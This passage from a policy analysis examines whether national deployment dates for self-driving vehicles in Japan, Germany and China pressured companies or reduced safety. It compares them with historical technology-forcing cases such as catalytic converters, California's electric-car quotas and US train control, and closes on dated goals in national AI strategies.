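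| Eiheiji, 2023 | Level 4 service in fiscal 2022 | A bicycle pedal | None reported |
| Cruise, San Francisco, 2023 | None | One serious injury | Not among the regulator's reasons |
| Xiaomi, 2025 | Level 3 at scale by 2025, which did not cover this car | Three deaths | None reported |
| Hachioji bus, 2025 | About 50 places by around fiscal 2025 | Three slight injuries | None reported |
| Baidu, Wuhan, 2026 | None falling due | Several rear-end collisions | None in the police's preliminary finding |
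| Waymo, California, 2026 | None | None reported | Not among the regulator's reasons |

The evidence that national deployment dates reduced safety margins is weak. No official body traced any of these automated-vehicle accidents to a state date, and in several the date did not apply to the vehicle. The timing of some approvals suggests that officials were trying to meet the dates, most clearly at Eiheiji, but there is no comparable sign that the dates determined what officials were willing to approve.

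The lack of a finding that deployment dates reduced safety margins is weak evidence that they didn't, because hardly anyone looked. The Columbia Board found schedule pressure by reading e-mails and briefing slides and by listening to employees who had reason to fear for their programme. If it had examined only the shuttle, it would have found the foam that struck the wing but not the schedule pressure. An investigator who studies only the vehicle, the road and the operator could miss schedule pressure in the same way. For the Japanese trials, investigators would need the subsidy applications, the original test plans and the records of which checks each team completed. If teams dropped more checks in February and March than in the autumn, that would be good evidence that the end of the fiscal year was reducing safety margins.

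## How did the dates press on companies?

The deployment dates in Japan, Germany and China carried no fines for late companies, so a carmaker could in principle ignore them. But a date could affect when a company's subsidy ended, how early it got a permit and what its investors expected. Companies had also set their own dates, often before governments did, so it is hard to say how much pressure the state added.

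### Subsidies with an end date

Small suppliers in Japan had the most reason to care about the national target. In 伊藤 (2023), *経済産業省における自動走行等の実現に向けた取組*, an industry ministry official explained that subsidised demonstration projects would create working examples in 50 places around the country by 2025. For a company selling driving systems to towns, each place was roughly one customer.

TIER IV, the company behind the open-source driving software Autoware, uses the national target of 50 places in its publicity. For example, it presented its platform for collecting data from roadside cameras and laser scanners as a contribution to the target. But 50 places are a small market. If each bought three vehicles, all suppliers together would sell 150, which could hardly pay for developing a driving system.

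Suppliers therefore needed the subsidised projects to continue, and the state granted the money one year at a time. A trial required only a Level 2 bus with a driver aboard, and a supplier could presumably earn money from the trial whether or not a Level 4 permit followed. This may help explain why Japan had many more trials than Level 4 permits.

In Germany the main federal programme for autonomous public transport ends in December 2026. In April 2026 *Finanzierung autonomer Mobilität*, an unsigned paper in parliament's lobbying register, called for €1.5 billion of start-up funding from 2027 to 2029. The money would go to three model regions, each with more than 2,000 driverless vehicles in regular operation. About a third would help public transport operators buy vehicles by covering 80 percent of the extra cost over conventional ones. The rest would subsidise every kilometre driven, at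 a rate that falls over time.

With 2,000 vehicles in a region, the request comes to €250,000 per vehicle, including about €87,500 to buy it and €54,000 a year to run it. The Hamburg project has cost about ten times as much per bus, though its budget also pays for research. The vehicle authority forecasts up to 10,000 autonomous buses by 2030. At the requested rate, even 6,000 would need about €1.5 billion of public money.

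The lobbyists justified the urgency by pointing to American and Chinese robotaxi companies entering Europe. They never mentioned the government's target years for regular operation, so those years don't seem to have worried the industry much.

### Permits for early movers

China's ministries put pressure on companies through permits. The law firm Han Kun (2023) interpreted the pilot programme of November 2023 as support for the government's 2025 goals. To join, a carmaker had to apply with an operator that could monitor the vehicles in real time and take responsibility for accidents, and a safety officer had to sit in the driver's seat.

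A company that did not take part risked having no approved car when its rivals did. But the reward for taking part was modest, since even the two models approved by the end of 2025 were not for sale to private buyers.

Local governments added their own encouragement. On 23 December 2023, 36 days after the national notice, Chongqing's economic commission and five other city departments (2023) issued local pilot rules, partly to speed up commercial use. Two years later, the carmaker Changan, which is headquartered in Chongqing, received one of the first two Level 3 approvals, for roads in that city. In its *上海市智能网联汽车发展报告（2025 年度）* (2026), Shanghai's working group on smart cars (上海市智能网联汽车测试与示范推进工作小组) boasted of having led the country and listed national firsts such as a training ground for automated driving.

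This competition helps companies, because a city that wants to be first will offer roads and quick permits. It could also tempt a company to start before its cars are ready. The Chongqing and Shanghai documents are evidence that officials wanted to lead, but not that they pushed any company to launch early.

Japan's industry ministry tried to speed up permits for everyone. *モビリティDX戦略について* (伊藤, 2025) describes a Level 4 committee in which operators and ministries share information about applications so that services can start sooner. The ministry also supports robotaxi development.

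### Roadmaps as market forecasts

Consultants turned the Chinese roadmap's figures into a forecast for investors. KPMG's *Levelling Up* (2022) calls them "government-established targets", although it names an industry alliance, CAICV, as the publisher and describes the document as market guidance. KPMG thought the 2025 target of more than half of sales was achievable and estimated that cars at Level 2 and above would reach about 50 percent. It also expected mass production of Level 3 cars to start in 2022, more than three years before the ministries approved the first two models.

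*How China Is Shaping the Autonomous Driving Industry*, a study by the Swedish trade promotion agency Business Sweden, also compares progress with the roadmap. It reports that Chinese automated driving had advanced in line with the roadmap, and that Level 2 cars made up 42.4 percent of new passenger car sales in the first half of 2023. An investor considering a sensor maker could infer from these reports that the state expected strong demand, but neither report contains evidence that an investor acted on that inference.

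The earlier investment boom had little to do with dates from the central government. According to KPMG, investment in the Chinese car sector rose sharply from 2014 and peaked in 2017. Companies, some from outside the industry, promised to develop and sell cars capable of autonomous driving within a few years, less than half the time a conventional mass-market model takes. Many failed, and their cars never got beyond the concept stage.

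The government's draft strategy came out in January 2018, after the boom had peaked. The engineers' first roadmap, from 2016, and a government plan of April 2017 may have encouraged late investors, but the boom was already under way. KPMG found that after the peak, investors examined companies more carefully and companies set more realistic goals. The government's 2025 targets, in force at the time, did not stop companies from becoming more cautious.

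### Selling driver assistance as smart driving

Roadmap targets that combined Levels 2 and 3 gave carmakers credit for selling Level 2 systems, which were easier to build. The market also rewarded Level 2. In February 2025 BYD put free "smart driving" features into at least 21 models, the cheapest at under $10,000, and Leapmotor and Toyota followed with similar cars, according to Reuters' *China bans 'smart' and 'autonomous' driving terms from vehicle ads* (2025). Chinese carmakers were then in the third year of a price war.

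A newspaper article, *智驾警钟再被敲响* (2025), collected companies' slogans, which promised buyers "zero takeovers" and said they could hold meetings while driving and deal with e-mail on the way to work. Some executives livestreamed long drives to show that they never had to touch the wheel. Several companies had announced Level 3 cars for 2025, the year given in the ministries' strategy, but the cars in their showrooms were basically Level 2.

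The 2025 date may have encouraged these announcements. It explains the advertising less well, because a company in a price war already has reason to exaggerate, and no carmaker received anything for helping the country reach 50 percent.

The authorities had begun to restrict the practice before the fatal Xiaomi crash of March 2025. CMS's *MIIT and SAMR Further Strengthening the Administration of Automobile Product Admission* dates the joint notice by the industry ministry and the market regulator to 25 February. A technical guide attached to it, *智能网联汽车产品准入、召回及软件在线升级管理与技术指南*, sets out what makers of Level 2 cars have to do:

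- **Names and advertising:** They may not use wording that implies a driver can use the system as automated driving.
- **Attention:** The car must detect when the driver stops paying attention, and stop safely if the driver ignores its warnings.
- **Testing:** Makers must combine simulation, closed tracks and public roads, and go on looking for dangerous situations in the first period of sales.
- **Remote updates:** Makers must check what new software changes in the car and register the update with the authorities.

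On 16 April 2025 the ministry called in nearly 60 people, most of them from carmakers, to explain the rules. Accounts of what it told them differ. *Chinese Regulator Forbids Carmakers From Overhyping Smart Driving Features* (Xiao, 2025) summarises the ministry's own statement, which required companies to test thoroughly, explain the limits of their systems and not exaggerate. Under the stricter rules in a transcript seen by Reuters, companies could no longer use "smart driving" or "autonomous driving" in advertisements for driver assistance, and could not test or improve such systems by remote update on customers' cars without approval. Two sources confirmed the leaked minutes to Caixin Global, but of these two terms, its *State reins in autonomous driving hype after deadly crash* (2025) mentions only "autonomous driving" as banned for Level 2.

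Energy Connects' *China Reining In Smart Driving Tech Weeks After Fatal Crash* describes a milder rule, under which companies file all updates but need approval only for major changes. This fits the February guide better, since that guide refers to registration. The police also warned that misleading advertisements could bring fines of five to ten times their cost.

The rule on updates matters most for schedule pressure. A carmaker that can change the software in cars it has already sold can meet a launch date with an unfinished system and use its customers as testers. Requiring approval for every major change makes this slower and riskier. Analysts told Reuters that the rules would raise costs and slow development. In August 2025 the two authorities drafted another notice, *关于加强智能网联新能源汽车产品召回、生产一致性监督管理与规范宣传的通知*, which would stop carmakers from letting drivers switch off attention monitoring.

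### Companies that asked for dates

Some companies wanted the state to set a date. In March 2025 Lei Jun, chief executive of Xiaomi and a deputy to China's national parliament, proposed a clear timeline for the mass production of self-driving cars. His goal was automated driving on motorways and city roads by 2026, according to Ma's *Framework for self-driving sector key to future edge* (2025). Lei complained in the Chinese text of the proposal, reposted by Laoyaoba, that companies found it hard to plan their products without an expected date. The fatal crash of a Xiaomi car happened about three weeks later. By March 2026 Lei was asking for rules on intelligent driving, according to Gasgoo's *Lei Jun's Five Proposals* (2026).

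His complaint makes commercial sense. A Level 3 car needs extra hardware, such as backup brakes and steering, which engineers must include in the design years before the first sale. If the law arrives two years late, the maker has paid for equipment that its customers aren't allowed to use. For such a company, a government's dated commitment is mainly a promise to have the rules ready.

Japanese carmakers also moved before the government did. *官民ITS構想・ロードマップ* (鈴木, 2021) lists announcements about automated driving by Nissan, Toyota and Honda in 2013, the year before the first national roadmap. They made their pledge for 2020 a month before Abe's remarks about the Games. In November 2016, an industry ministry official, 奥田 (2016), showed Level 3 in 2020 and Level 4 in 2025, both marked "brought forward", in *自動走行に関する経済産業省の取組*. The Games probably influenced both the companies and the ministry.

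The industry was also involved when officials wrote the plans. The working group on road traffic under the IT Strategic Headquarters held joint meetings with the state research programme. According to a Cabinet Office membership list, the programme's director in April 2018 was Toyota's Kuzumaki, and two of the three deputies came from Nissan and Honda. The same companies held these posts in June 2022 (SIP-adus' *SIP第2期自動運転 推進委員会 構成員* (2022)). A deputy head of Toyota's Olympic department, representing the carmakers' association, led the task force for the trials on Tokyo's waterfront (Cabinet Office, 2018).

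For its roadmap of driverless services, the industry ministry asked carmakers and operators when they expected to launch, according to slides published by SIP-adus. A company's guess could therefore become part of a national plan, which the company could then show to investors. TIER IV's founder, Shinpei Kato, sits on a ministry panel on mobility with executives from Toyota, Honda and Nissan and an analyst from Goldman Sachs (METI's *第４回モビリティDX検討会 委員名簿*). Membership lists don't show who proposed which date. A ministry that left the engineers out would probably choose worse dates.

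In China, government departments wrote the smart-car strategy, while the engineers' society and the industry alliance CAICV produced the roadmap. Companies probably had more influence over the roadmap, which was not binding, than over the strategy.

### Dates that companies set themselves

Companies made bold promises in places where no government had set a date.

| Company | Its promise | What followed | State date at the time |
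|---|---|---|---|
| Nissan, 2013 | Several affordable self-driving cars by 2020 | Hands-off driver assistance on motorways, at Level 2, from 2019 | None |
| Ford, 2016 | Level 4 cars for ride services in 2021 | Ford closed down its partner Argo AI in 2022 | None |
| General Motors and Cruise, 2017 | Robotaxis in dense cities in 2019 | Paid driverless rides from June 2022 | None |
| Several Chinese carmakers | Level 3 cars on sale in 2025 | Two models approved in December 2025, none for private buyers | Level 3 at scale by 2025 |
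| Changan, 2026 | Level 3 mass production in 2027, commercial Level 4 in 2028 | Not yet due | Large-scale automated driving by 2030 |

General Motors gave investors the 2019 date in November 2017, and Cruise, its robotaxi subsidiary, conceded in July 2019 that it would miss that date. When California let Cruise charge for driverless rides, the permit covered only part of San Francisco, at night and at up to 30 miles per hour. If that counts as the promised service, the goal took about 55 months instead of 25, a slip ratio of 2.2. That is higher than the 1.5 for Eiheiji and the expected 1.9 for China's Level 3 goal. One company isn't a fair sample, but its delay shows that investors and rivals can push a company to set an unrealistic date without a government target.

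The dates given by Changan, Volkswagen and Huawei suggest that companies pay more attention to rules than to targets. In Gasgoo's *Changan's Zhang Xiaoyu* (2026), the company's chief scientist puts Level 3 mass production in 2027. Volkswagen plans to deliver Level 3 in China in the second half of that year, according to China Daily's *VW targets rollout of L3 capabilities in China in 2027* (2026), and the head of Huawei's car technology business also expects large-scale use in 2027. The binding national standard takes effect that year, so companies will know what requirements their cars have to meet. The government's target for large-scale use is 2030.

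Managers at state-owned Changan may feel political pressure that Volkswagen's don't, but they also have a commercial reason to hurry. Changan has spent more than 60 billion yuan on smart-driving technology, and one of its vice presidents, He Gang, expects only five or six competitive suppliers to be left in China by around 2028.

Government dates probably added little to the pressure on large carmakers, which had already made their own promises and feared their rivals more than a missed national target. The dates mattered more to companies that depended on public projects. A Japanese supplier that sells to subsidised towns can't easily delay, because the towns may have no money later.

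## When does a fixed date bring a technology forward?

Most dates for self-driving vehicles slipped, but dated requirements have worked in other fields. A 1970 American law gave carmakers about four years to clean up their exhaust, and a 2008 law gave railways seven years to install automatic braking. Both industries finished years late, but catalytic converters and automatic braking systems are now in everyday use. Governments that set dates for autonomous driving hoped for a similar result.

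### The case for a date, and the objections

Coordination is probably the best reason to set a date. American railways run trains on one another's tracks, so a company that installs automatic braking on its own line gains little if visiting locomotives can't read the signals. GAO's *Positive Train Control*, a 2015 report by Congress's auditors, mentions a freight railway with 260 visiting locomotives. Each company has a reason to wait for the others, which a common date removes. But a date coordinates only people who expect it to hold. California kept changing its rules for electric cars, and a study by the Public Policy Institute of California (PPIC, 2007) found that the changes left companies unsure about demand and may have slowed innovation.

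A date also puts pressure on a government to keep its promise, because the public can see when it fails. This works poorly when the same government also writes the next plan, as in Japan and China. But stronger pressure can lead officials to cut testing. NASA's managers believed they would lose political support if they missed the date for the space station, and they cut back tests.

A fixed date forces engineers to make choices they might otherwise put off for years, but those choices are not always good. American railways could add automatic braking to their existing signals or install a more advanced system that tracks every train continuously and would also have let them run more trains and save fuel. The Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)* (2018) reports that, because of the cost and the deadline, no railway was installing the advanced system.

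Politicians also set dates to keep up with other countries. A rival's date is often a guess too, so a country that matches it learns nothing about whether the technology is ready. Waiting can be less risky. According to the National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006), European governments required new exhaust controls only after those controls had succeeded on the American market. Europeans had dirtier air for longer, but their governments didn't have to require an unproven device. The argument for racing is stronger when the first country to succeed keeps the industry, as China's leaders hoped to do with electric cars.

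### Why dates tend to be too early

A government with good reasons for setting a date can still pick too early a year, because people tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take. Psychologists call this the planning fallacy. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked students when they would finish their theses. On average, the students predicted 33.9 days and took 55.5. Even their average estimate for how long they would need if everything went as badly as possible, 48.6 days, was too short.

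The researchers found that people imagine the steps of their plan instead of recalling how earlier projects went. When reminded of past delays, people dismiss them as bad luck that won't happen again. *Backward planning*, a later paper, describes the same people as knowing that similar tasks had taken longer.

It is less clear that the planning fallacy applies to governments. Buehler and colleagues found that people underestimated their own completion times but not other people's, and a ministry that announces when carmakers will be ready is predicting other people's work. But Japan's industry ministry asked the carmakers for their own launch dates, which would have reintroduced the bias. Some governments may also choose an early year on purpose to hurry companies along, so a delay alone can't show whether officials were optimistic or tactical.

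The usual remedy for overoptimistic schedules is to forecast from how long similar projects took. The essay *Planning Fallacy* advises doing this "without considering any of the special properties of this project", and preferably asking an experienced outsider. But it is hard to decide which projects are similar. A minister who wants driverless buses soon can compare them with airport shuttles, while a sceptic can compare them with the automated highway that never opened.

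### What technology forcing means

Technology forcing is a legal requirement that industry cannot meet with existing technology, meant to make it develop new technology. Under the National Research Council's narrower definition, the regulator sets a limit and a deadline, leaves the choice of technology open, and relies on methods that have worked in experiments or pilots but aren't yet in wide commercial use.

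The Japanese, German and Chinese deployment dates were not technology forcing by either definition, because no law obliged a carmaker to sell a self-driving car. Technology forcing makes companies responsible for meeting a date, but these governments only encouraged companies to believe in one.

American lawmakers turned to forcing technology after waiting for it had failed. In the 1950s a Los Angeles official wanted to require exhaust controls on new cars, but the county's lawyers told him he couldn't until a satisfactory device was on the market, so carmakers had little reason to perfect one. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, the Justice Department sued the carmakers in 1969 for allegedly colluding to keep clean technology off the market, and settled the case that year.

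### The catalytic converter

The Clean Air Act amendments of 1970 required new cars to emit 90 percent less carbon monoxide, hydrocarbons and nitrogen oxides by 1975. Nobody knew how carmakers would do it. Edmund Muskie, the senator behind the law, said that industries would have to do "what seems to be impossible at the present time". In 1972 a General Motors vice president, Earnest Starkman, told Congress that fitting catalytic converters to every 1975 model could conceivably stop all production. His warning comes from *Clean Air Act of 1970* by the Cry Wolf Project, an advocacy archive of failed industry warnings, so it isn't a fair sample of industry predictions.

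Production continued, and the share of new American cars with a catalytic converter rose from zero in the 1974 model year to more than 80 percent in 1975. These early converters removed carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons but not nitrogen oxides. Regulators and Congress postponed the full limits several times. Three-way converters, which treat all three pollutants, spread in 1981, after Congress had loosened the nitrogen oxide limit.

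The most famous success of technology forcing missed its date but still did what Congress wanted. Cars on the road today are 99 percent cleaner than in 1970, according to Live Science's *California declared war on smog in the 1970s*, though later, stricter limits account for part of that.

The government also did work that carmakers couldn't do. Lead in petrol spoils a catalyst, so regulators had to make sure that drivers could buy unleaded fuel. Regulators could also measure the result. In the procedure the National Research Council describes, a maker ages a catalyst artificially, fits it to a prototype and measures the exhaust before the model goes on sale. Makers and regulators later test cars that people have driven, and regulators can order a recall.

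### California's electric cars

In September 1990 the California Air Resources Board applied the same idea to zero-emission cars. These had to make up 2 percent of large carmakers' sales in the state from 1998, 5 percent from 2001 and 10 percent from 2003 (Collantes and Sperling, 2008, *The origin of California's zero emission vehicle mandate*). The rule applied fully to seven companies, which could trade credits or pay $5,000 for each car they fell short.

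The fine was small when spread across all the cars a company sold. A company that sold 100,000 cars in 1998, none of them electric, would have owed $10 million, or $100 per car. If it expected to lose more than $5,000 on each electric car, paying the fine would have been cheaper than selling them.

In practice, only battery cars could meet the quota, and there was little evidence for them. A 1989 study, partly funded by an electricity company, reported new batteries with a range of up to 122 miles, but these were demonstration models. Los Angeles had invited companies to supply 10,000 electric cars by 1995, but the winning company delivered one prototype hybrid.

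The board reviewed its programme every two years. In 1992 and 1994 it decided that carmakers were on course for 1998. Before the next review, its expert panel found that batteries ready for production gave only about half the target range of 100 miles. In 1996 the board dropped the 1998 and 2001 quotas and kept the one for 2003. It feared that poor cars would put buyers off for years.

Brown's *The Civic Shaping of Technology* (2001) disputes the board's claim that its decision was purely technical. Some experts contested the panel's findings, car and oil companies had lobbied hard, and most public comments opposed any change. The panel's figure also doesn't show whether anyone would buy a car with a 50-mile range, which might have been enough for a household's second car. Brown argues persuasively that the board had a choice, but either option would have been risky.

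People still disagree about whether the quotas failed. PPIC found that they had done little to make batteries better or cheaper, and blamed the board for tying its goals to one advanced technology and overestimating how soon it would be ready. The Los Angeles Times' *1990 Vote Was the Spark That Drove Electric Cars* credits the quotas with General Motors' EV1, the first mass-produced electric car in about 75 years, and quotes Daniel Sperling's view that they "jump-started innovation". Sperling, co-author of the 2008 study, joined the board in 2007. Both views could be right, since a rule can lead a company to build a car without making the car worth buying. After the retreat, the board moved toward hybrids (Legal Planet's *California's Electric Car Culture*, 2024).

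### Trains that brake by themselves

On 12 September 2008 a commuter train in Chatsworth, California, passed a red signal and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. Its driver had probably been texting. Five weeks later a new law gave railways until the end of 2015 to install positive train control, which brakes a train automatically if it is about to collide, speed or enter a closed section. Congress specified which accidents the system had to prevent and let the railways choose the technology.

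Engineers had worked on such systems since 1983, and some of the systems worked, but nobody had found a nationwide rollout worth the cost. Twenty-five years of voluntary effort had not produced a national network, so the law deserves much of the credit for the one that exists now.

The date was unrealistic. GAO found in 2015 that 20 of the 29 railways it examined expected to finish one to five years late. Component suppliers were few and slow, and the railways had to make their systems work together. The public transport association, quoted in Metro Magazine's *FRA Report Finds Most Railroads Will Miss PTC Deadline*, said the technology had not been mature in 2008. Its members had an interest in saying so, but the record supports the claim.

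Two months before the deadline, Congress moved it to the end of 2018, with up to two more years for some railways. To qualify for the extra time, a railway first had to install all its equipment, obtain its radio frequencies and agree a new schedule with the regulator. On 29 December 2020, two days before the final deadline, the Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced that the system was running on all 57,536 required miles. The law had originally covered about 70,000 miles, but the regulator had let railways drop lines that would no longer carry passengers or the most toxic cargo.

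Both delay and haste put people at risk. Two fatal Amtrak accidents, in December 2017 and February 2018, happened on lines where installation was still under way. A former official of the regulator described what it was allowing because of the deadline as "shortcuts". After a 2011 collision in China killed 40 people, investigators found that the train control system had not been tested enough.

A date can also bring forward a technology that isn't worth its price. The regulator estimated in 2009 that the system would prevent about $90 million of harm a year and cost $850 million a year to maintain, on top of billions to install. The law didn't cover trespassers or level crossings, which are involved in about 95 percent of American rail deaths.

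### China's electric cars

China's government fell far short of its first dated target for electric cars but met its recent ones early. In 2009 it set a goal of producing 500,000 by 2011, according to the Belfer Center's *Electric Vehicles in China*. Carmakers sold 3,181 electric and hybrid cars in 2011. Batteries were expensive, foreign makers faced trade barriers, and the country's many small carmakers couldn't afford much research. By the end of 2012, only seven of 25 pilot cities had reached their target of 1,000 cars, the Council on Foreign Relations reported.

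The next plan, from 2012, called for 500,000 new energy vehicles by 2015 and five million by 2020, and China narrowly missed both targets. Makers had produced about 450,000 by the end of 2015, according to *The Summary of Chinese NEV's Development During The 12th Five-Year*. At the end of 2020, 4.92 million were on the road, according to ICCT's *China's New Energy Vehicle Industrial Development Plan for 2021 to 2035* (2021).

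Then the targets became easy to meet. China's State Council wanted about 20 percent of new cars to be electric or plug-in hybrid by 2025, and the share reached 25.6 percent in 2022. China then set a target of 45 percent by 2027 and met it in 2024. *China's Electric Vehicle Horizon* (Lou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) counts 13 provinces above 45 percent that year in its main text but 16 in its summary. Hainan province reached 62 percent in 2024, a year ahead of its target of 60 percent, while Tibet was still below 20 percent.

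Target dates played only a small part in China's shift to electric cars. Between 2009 and 2020 the state spent more than 140 billion yuan on purchase subsidies. Since 2017 carmakers have had to meet production quotas or buy credits to avoid penalties, and in Shanghai buyers of electric cars could skip number-plate fees of up to 95,000 yuan. The 20 percent target was also modest. The industry ministry had announced 25 percent in December 2019, according to MacroPolo's *Electrifying* (2020), and carmakers would have met that in 2022 too.

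The same 2020 plan gave no number for its 2025 goal of commercial self-driving vehicles in limited areas. The planners could use ten years of sales figures for electric cars but had none for self-driving cars.

### How late is late?

The slip ratio can also be written in terms of the delay:

slip ratio = time taken / time promised = 1 + delay / time promised

The October 2008 law on train control set a deadline of the end of 2015, but the railways finished in December 2020. They took 12.2 years instead of 7.2, or 1.7 times as long.

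| Goal | Counted from | Promised | Taken | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train control | Law, October 2008 | 7.2 years | 12.2 years | 1.7 |
| Civil drones in shared US airspace | Act, February 2012 | 3.6 years | 4.5 years | 1.25 |
| A third of US ground combat vehicles unmanned | Act, October 2000 | 15.2 years | More than 26 years | At least 1.7 |
| Level 3 cars at scale in China | Strategy, February 2020 | 5.9 years | 10.9 years, if reached by the end of 2030 | 1.9 |
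| US exhaust limits | Act, December 1970 | 4 to 5 years | 10 to 11 years | 2.2 to 2.6 |
| 500,000 electric cars in China | Plan, early 2009 | 2.8 years | About 7 years | 2.5 |
| Electric cars at 20 percent of Chinese sales | Plan, late 2020 | 5.2 years | 2.2 years at most | 0.4 |

These figures are sensitive to the start date, because the same delay produces a higher ratio when the promised period is shorter. Counting train control from January 2010, when the regulator issued its detailed rule, raises the ratio to 1.8, though the delay is still five years.

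The choice of end point matters more. The drone figure counts integration as complete with the rule for small drones flown within the pilot's sight. If integration includes flights beyond the pilot's sight, for which the regulator had only proposed a rule by August 2025, the ratio is at least 3.7. For Chinese Level 3, only 1.2 of the ratio reflects time that has already passed, and the rest assumes that the ministries keep their new date. If the count starts from the January 2018 draft and the two models approved in December 2025 qualify as cars "on the market", the ratio is 2.6.

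The Army's slip ratio is a lower bound that grows by about 0.07 a year for as long as the goal is unmet. It currently equals the railways' ratio, although the railways finished and the Army gave up. The catalytic converter is one of the best results in the table but has one of the worst ratios, because the ratio measures how accurate the forecast was, and a good law can include an inaccurate forecast.

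Even so, the ratios can help with new dates. In September 2026, China's ministries set a target of large-scale automated driving by 2030, which allows 52 months. At a ratio of 1.7, near the middle of the table, it would take until early 2034. This estimate is rough, because the list includes only recorded goals and because electric cars show that a market can also move faster than planners expect. But a forecaster who expects 2030 should be able to explain why this target will slip less than most.

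### What separated the successes from the failures

Five conditions seem to matter. The table shows how far each case met them when the government set the date.

| Condition | US exhaust limits, 1970 | California's quotas, 1990 | Train control, 2008 | Chinese electric cars, 2020 | Self-driving dates, 2015 to 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable result | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sometimes |
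| Known technical route | Partly | Only in demonstrations | Yes, but not across companies | Yes, already on sale | Only in demonstrations |
| Penalty | No certificate, no sale | $5,000 per missing car | Fines | Credits to buy | None |
| Open way to postpone | Yes | Review every two years | Added in 2015, with conditions | Not needed | Rarely |
| Failures show up in testing | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Often not |

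California met nearly all the conditions that Congress met in 1970, and the board still had to retreat. The main difference was the technical route, which suggests that this condition matters most. Five cases are too few to prove it, and it's easy to find conditions that fit once the results are known. It is also hard to judge a technical route in advance. In 1970 carmakers said the limits were impossible to meet, and in 1990 batteries seemed good enough.

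A penalty has to be believable as well as large. By late 2015 so many railways were going to miss the deadline that enforcing the law would have disrupted much of the country's rail traffic, and freight companies used this to press Congress for more time, as Transport Topics' *GAO Urges Congress to Allow Rail-Safety Deadline Extension* reported. The extension worked better because it set conditions that each railway could meet or fail separately, which kept more pressure on the railways than a later date alone would have.

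### Where autonomous driving stood

Some of the dates for autonomous driving came with targets that outsiders could check, such as Japan's 50 places and the Chinese draft's goal that half of new cars be smart cars. Even then, officials hadn't settled what counted as a place or a smart car. Outsiders had no way to check Abe's "autonomous driving society" or Germany's "largest" operating area.

The technical route was about as clear as California's had been in 1990. Cars had driven themselves on a closed motorway in 1997 and across a desert in 2005, and by 2016 Google's test cars had covered more than a million miles. This would satisfy the National Research Council's requirement of a successful pilot, but it didn't show how much work remained. Engineers can measure how far a car's emissions exceed the legal limit, but fixing every driving failure seen so far doesn't reveal how many others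 remain.

The biggest difference from the exhaust limits was in testing. A laboratory can measure a car's exhaust in an afternoon, but showing that a self-driving car kills no more people than human drivers do takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving. Developers could find common failures on a test track, but the rare ones appeared on public roads.

That is also why the lack of a penalty was probably fortunate. If a carmaker rushes out a poor catalyst to avoid a fine, the car pollutes too much and the regulator recalls it, but poor driving software may kill somebody before anyone notices the fault. Penalties for missing a deadline suit technologies whose failures are easy to detect and don't kill people. For other technologies, it is safer to fine a company for missing a test or hiding its results than for missing a launch.

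The governments could easily have created a public procedure for postponing their target dates, since this needed no engineering. A Japanese roadmap, for example, could have stated which tests had to succeed by which year, and what would happen to the date if they didn't. Instead, ministries in Japan and China usually published a new target without explaining what had happened to the old one, so neither companies nor the public learned why the technology was late.

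By late 2026 robotaxis had a measured injury record in the cities Waymo serves, and several companies were selling rides. A target for the number of cities with robotaxis would now resemble China's 2020 target for electric cars, which built on a product already on sale. A target for private Level 3 cars would still look more like California's in 1990, because makers in Germany are withdrawing their Level 3 cars and China has approved its first models for only a few roads.

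## What follows for AI strategies that set dated goals?

Governments now set dated goals for artificial intelligence in general, and several of those dates have passed. Some goals concern capability (what AI systems can do), some concern adoption (how many people or firms use them), and others concern institutions, such as laws, standards and shared computing platforms, which a government can largely deliver by itself.

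### The dates so far

In July 2017, China's State Council published the oldest of the plans still running. DigiChina's *China's 'New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan'* (2017), an English translation, gives its three steps. Chinese AI would match the world's most advanced by 2020 and lead in some areas by 2025, and China would be the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. The steps include no test of whether these capability goals have been met. Their only numerical targets are for the size of the industry, a rough measure of adoption. Sales of the "core" AI industry would exceed 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030.

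China's AI industry grew much faster than the State Council planned. An institute under the industry ministry estimated that it exceeded 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, up 40 percent from 2024, according to China Daily's *AI industry surpasses 1.2t yuan in '25* (2026). By that estimate, China passed its 2030 figure five years early, a slip ratio of 0.63 at most. But nobody knows how much of the growth is real, because the State Council gave no starting figure. Caixin Global's *China Outlines Ambitions to Become World Leader in AI by 2025* (2017) used an outside estimate of 15.2 billion yuan for 2017. If both estimates are right, the industry grew 79-fold in eight years, though some of that increase may come from counting more companies as AI companies.

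The State Council also wanted initial AI laws and regulations by 2025. China had binding rules for recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI by 2023, so it met this loosely worded goal, although it still had no general AI law at the end of 2025.

The American dates are more recent and closer together. On 24 November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to give scientists a shared platform of supercomputers, federal data and AI agents. His executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), set the energy secretary deadlines counted in days, including 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges for AI. The department published 26 in February 2026, according to Nuclear News' *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (2026).

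The secretary also needed a plan by day 120, 24 March, for bringing in outside data with suitable cybersecurity. In slides dated three days later, the Department of Energy (2026) wrote that an expert group was still devising a plan for cybersecurity and user vetting. This may have been a separate plan, but if it was the same one, the department missed the milestone on safeguards.

The most important deadline was day 270, 21 August 2026. By then the secretary had to "seek to demonstrate an initial operating capability" of the platform for at least one challenge, if money was available. In February the mission's director, Darío Gil, had promised a "minimum viable product" during the year, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year* (2026). The department showed the platform to an audience in Washington on 22 July, 30 days early.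 FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026) reports that the demonstration was a pre-recorded video, which disappointed some of the audience, and that 278 research teams would get access later. A video is weaker evidence than the car rides in San Diego in 1997, so "met in name" is a fair description of the deadline's status that day.

The order set no overall goal for the mission. Officials later added the goal of doubling the productivity and impact of American research within a decade. In July the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) described the aim as doubling "R&D output". That is a different goal, because if Congress doubled the research budget and every laboratory worked as before, output would double but productivity would stay the same. FedScoop reported that officials were still identifying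 measures of success after they had set the goal.

For the Genesis Mission's first anniversary, the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026) reported 297 projects, 369 institutions and $2.5 billion in donated tools and computing. These figures measure effort, as did Japan's count of places that had held trials.
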